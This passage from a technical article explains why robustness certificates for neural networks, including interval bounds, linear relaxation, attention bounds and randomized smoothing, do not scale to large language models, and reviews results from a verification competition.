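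A single edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The film was good" becomes "The film was bad". If a certificate covers every one-word substitution in the first sentence, it proves that the classifier gives both sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong.

*CluCERT* (2025) therefore allows only substitutions from a list of likely synonyms and filters the results by similarity of meaning. It tests 1,000 altered versions of each text and reports a certified radius measured in words. This radius depends on sampling, as CertMoE's does. It covers only the listed substitutions, some of which may change the meaning of a particular sentence.

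Language models can also be too stable. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on programming tasks. After the researchers deleted 90% of the tokens in a task, about 85% of the resulting programs still passed the original tests, which suggests that the models had reproduced memorized solutions. Fewer than half of the models adapted when changing one word or unit reversed what the task required. A model that fails in this way would still satisfy a certificate that its output stays the same.

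For generated text, the meaning of "the same output" is uncertain. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies tokens against changes to the training data. It builds on a method in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the output. Changing one training example affects at most one model, which can switch its vote from the leading token to a rival. Each change therefore shrinks the lead by at most 2, so a lead of 2k + 1 votes survives k changes. This is the half-gap rule applied to votes. But the certificate counts every different token as a failure, including harmless alternatives with nearly the same meaning.

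## Why do the certificates not reach large models?

The certificates described so far cover small networks, single parts of larger ones, or very small changes. Computing time is only part of the reason. IBP takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run, so anyone who can run a language model could also compute interval bounds for it. But the intervals would be far too wide to certify most of the model's decisions.

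### More units, nearer boundaries

The pattern radius is the smallest of many distances, one per unit, so it tends to shrink as a network grows. Suppose N units have independent distances, each with probability density p near zero. A given unit then has its boundary within a small distance r with probability about pr, so

P(no boundary within r) ≈ (1 − pr)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᴺᵖʳ

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/(Np) and median 0.69/(Np). Doubling the number of units halves the expected radius.

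Lee and colleagues' digit classifier had 1,200 units and a median radius of 0.0006, which corresponds to a density of about 0.96. A language model evaluates its units at every token. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward units, so it performs about 37 million unit evaluations on a text of 1,000 tokens. If these were ReLU units with the same density, the median radius would be about 0.00000002, less than the spacing between neighboring float32 numbers just below 1. This extrapolation is rough because the density depends on the model and the scale of its inputs.

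Real distances are not independent either. Whatever the dependence between them, the chance that some boundary lies within r is at most about Npr, so the typical radius cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/N. It can shrink more slowly. If all the units shared one boundary, for example, adding more units with that boundary would not change the radius. Training can also push boundaries away from the data, as Lee and colleagues' regularizer does, which lowers p, the density near zero.

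The same reasoning applies to routers. Qwen1.5-MoE selects experts 24,000 times when processing a text of 1,000 tokens, and the smallest margin among those selections limits the certificate for the whole route.

### Intervals that outgrow the changes

A certificate for one unit does not depend on this minimum, but its bounds have to pass through every earlier layer. Take an untrained linear layer with n inputs and n outputs, whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The average absolute value of a weight is √(2/π)/√n, or about 0.8/√n. IBP multiplies the radius by the sum of n absolute weights, which is about

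n × 0.8/√n = 0.8√n

For n = 1,024, this factor is about 25.5. The effects of a random perturbation, by contrast, have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If the input changes are independent with variance s², each output changes with variance n × (1/n) × s² = s², so the perturbation keeps its size.

The table follows both through several such layers, in multiples of the starting radius.

| Layers | IBP radius | True worst case for one unit | Typical random change |
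|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 652 | 25.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 million | 25.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 118 trillion | 25.5 | 1 |

The true worst case hardly grows because ten linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer, whose weights again have a variance of about 1/n. IBP therefore overestimates the worst case by a factor of more than four trillion after ten layers.

Back-substitution multiplies the layers out and would give the exact answer here, but ReLUs prevent this because every unstable unit needs an approximation. ReLUs slow the growth of the intervals a little, since a unit that is always off passes on nothing and a unit whose interval is centered on zero passes on half its width. But they also weaken the signal, and the usual choice of starting weights compensates by doubling the variance. Together, these effects lower the factor for each further layer to about 18, which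 still compounds to trillions after ten layers.

Dividing all the weights by 25.5 would keep the intervals from growing, but it wouldn't help, because the signal would shrink by the same factor at every layer. How a unit distributes its weight matters more. If a unit has s equal weights whose squares add up to 1, IBP multiplies the radius by √s, which is 2 for four inputs and 32 for 1,024. Certified training can find weights that keep the intervals narrow, but it takes a lot of computation. In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because training with convex relaxations did not scale to it. The tightest relaxation they tested did not even scale to TinyImageNet.

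Lipschitz bounds grow more slowly in this example. A random layer of this kind stretches no vector to more than about twice its length, so ten layers stretch it by at most a factor of about 1,000. According to Cullen and colleagues, certificates from such bounds can be ten times faster to compute than randomized smoothing, but they work for fewer architectures and often have smaller radii.

### Proved limits of cheap bounds

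Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis fails to prove some true statement about its robustness around those points. For any radius below half the spacing between points, they also construct a finite set of points that no network with one hidden layer can classify in a way that interval analysis can prove robust at that radius.

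*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that any network has a close approximation that interval bounds can verify. But the known construction is likely to be exponential in the size of the input domain, so it offers no practical way to convert an existing model.

Linear relaxation also limits how tight a bound can be. When a ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest convex region containing its graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A sound method that replaces each unit separately with a convex region must include this whole triangle, so its bound can be no tighter than the optimum over all the triangles.

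In the earlier example with the ball of radius 0.8 around (1, 1.5), this optimum is the inconclusive −0.2 that linear relaxation found for z₃, so no method of this kind can prove that unit 3 is stable there. Salman and colleagues, who described this barrier in 2019, used more than 22 processor-years to compute the optimum for image classifiers and found that it was not much better than the bounds from faster methods. Getting past the barrier requires treating several units together or splitting into cases.

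Each unstable unit can double the number of cases that splitting produces. By the density argument, about Npε units have a boundary within a distance ε, so at a fixed ε the number of unstable units grows in proportion to N. With p = 0.96 and ε = 0.1, there are about 115 unstable units in a network of 1,200 and 1,150 in a network of 12,000. The largest possible number of cases therefore grows exponentially with N. Verifiers usually examine far fewer cases than this, but keeping the worst case from growing requires shrinking ε in proportion to 1/N.

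### Attention multiplies uncertain numbers

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. A token's score is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which it also computes from the tokens.

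When both tokens vary, each score is a sum of products of uncertain numbers. Verifiers can bound every product with linear formulas. For instance, if q is at least 1 and k is at least 2, then (q − 1)(k − 2) is never negative, so qk is at least 2q + k − 2. The upper ends of the intervals give a second lower bound in the same way. With both bounds, the error is at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. A GPT-2 head adds 64 products and divides by 8, so intervals of width 0.5 allow an error of up to 64 × 0.0625 / 8 = 0.5 in the score, which can change the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of 1.65.

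The softmax needs bounds as well. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound possible from the score intervals alone, when each token contributes a fixed value. The weighted average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. Only where to split the tokens into these two groups is unknown, so a program needs to try K + 1 combinations for K tokens instead of 2ᴷ.

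In tests on small attention models that tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with ε = 0.03 and each image divided into 16 tokens, this bound certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. On the task of classifying all ten digits, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. In tests on artificial data at a smaller ε, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more.

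Even the tightest bound of this kind leaves out the dependence between a token's score and its value, which come from the same vector. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. One has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score t and value 1 − t, where t lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The highest possible output is 0.57, at t = −0.5. Separate intervals give a bound of 0.93 by combining the highest weight, 0.62, with the highest value, 1.5, although no input produces both.

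*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) avoids this error with an optimization problem that tracks the products of attention weights and token changes. Halving the radius reduces the error of the resulting bounds to about a quarter, compared with about half for interval bounds. On GPT-2 small, the new bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN for every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

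The certificates also take a lot of time and memory to compute. Bounding one direction of one head's output took a median of 22 seconds for the fifth token in a text and 382 seconds for the thirteenth, and used up to 18 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, bounding one direction for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at the thirteenth token would take about 15 hours, and the results would still not cover how errors combine from layer to layer.

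Ataei proves that the query–key product, not the softmax, makes the problem hard. If the query is fixed, an exact answer is easy to compute. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its value along the chosen direction. The output can reach a level λ only if some input makes

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) (hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

Each term depends on a different token, so a program can maximize the terms separately and then search for the highest λ that passes. This took a median of 0.13 seconds per case on GPT-2.

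If the query can vary within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. When the score between them can move by a moderate amount (between 1.12 and 2), no polynomial-time method can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range unless P = NP. Any fast method that has to handle such cases will therefore give loose bounds on some of them.

Lists of allowed words are easier to certify than boxes. If each of 20 tokens has ten possible replacements, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but Ataei's method needs only about 2,000 scores to find the exact worst case for one head. The method requires each token to vary independently, which in a transformer holds only for the first layer because later hidden vectors mix information from several tokens.

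Normalization loosens the bounds further because it divides a vector by a measure of its own size. For example, the vector (x, −x) normalizes to (1, −1) for every positive x. But if x lies between 1 and 3 and a verifier bounds the numerator and the divisor separately, it computes a range of 1/3 to 3 for the first coordinate. Ataei avoids this step by applying the perturbation after normalization.

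### What verifiers can settle now

The annual verification competition illustrates these difficulties. Kaulen and colleagues report 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025, and the competition grew to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track, where the time limit averaged 141 seconds per problem. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks, based on the report by Ladner and colleagues.

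| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators with a built-in check | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
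| Traffic-sign classifiers with on/off units | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is slightly larger than GPT-2 small, yet the winner settled every problem about it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have about a fortieth as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but the winner settled a smaller share of the transformer problems in the same time. The designers of both benchmarks had left out the images that CROWN could verify on its own. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the designers had replaced their usual normalization with a kind that is linear after training.

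Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, leaving few that could expose a false proof. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a required counterexample.

The traffic-sign networks are especially relevant to internal decisions because each hidden unit makes a discrete choice, with its output jumping between +1 and −1. The tools found counterexamples in all 36 settled cases and proved none of the properties. Some of the perturbations were as large as 15 grey levels, so many of the properties may have been false.

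The overall figure of 94% may overstate the share of practical problems that verifiers can settle. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and they may favor problems their tools can handle. The winner settled 38 of 60 problems on a benchmark that used image classifiers trained to be certifiable and deliberately included hard cases.

### What weaker guarantees give up

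One response is to certify fewer decisions. Under the density argument, choosing 10 units out of 10,000 makes the expected distance to the nearest boundary about a thousand times as long. The certificate then doesn't cover the other 9,990 units, so it can't support an explanation that depends on them. The bounds still have to pass through every layer before the chosen units. Zhong and colleagues remove stable units, but those units must first be proved stable, so loose bounds limit this method too.

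Allowing fewer kinds of change is often more effective. The image generators in the competition have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, few enough for a verifier to split the input range. The proof then covers only changes that these five numbers can describe. This restriction matters little for some controllers, whose inputs describe every situation of interest, but for a photograph or a text, a few chosen directions leave out most of the changes that an attacker or an ordinary user could make.

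A proof that certifies one component, such as an attention head, is exact for that component. But it has to assume which vectors can reach the component, and it doesn't cover what later layers do with the output. Connecting several such proofs also makes errors multiply, the same problem that limits certificates for routes through experts.

Randomized smoothing, the voting method that CertMoE adapts, avoids bounds on the inside of the network altogether. For images, each voting copy contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability of at least p₁ under the noise and every other label at most p₂, the vote cannot change for any l2 change smaller than

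r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula does not depend explicitly on the network's depth or width, and Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing works with almost any architecture.

Randomized smoothing requires many runs of the model, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Even if all n noisy runs agree on a label, that label's true probability could be as low as α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 1,000 runs can certify a radius of at most 1.23 and 100,000 runs at most 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation raises the limit by little more than half.

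The certificate also applies to the vote, not to a single run. If someone smooths an internal decision by voting on whether a unit is on, the vote might come out "on" even though the unit is off in the one run they are trying to interpret.

Statistical guarantees take even less computation. If a decision stays the same in 3,000 random tests, then with 95% confidence it changes in at most 0.1% of cases drawn in the same way. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, include a related method, conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to set bounds that will contain new outputs with a chosen probability. Ladner and colleagues report that it scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

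Such a guarantee is useful when new inputs resemble the tested ones and rare failures are tolerable, but it does not protect against someone who searches for those failures. SobolBox, another competitor, combines sampling with optimization and can declare a property true when all the outputs it finds satisfy it. On the image generators, it answered 19 of 21 problems correctly, but the penalties for the other two left it with a negative score.
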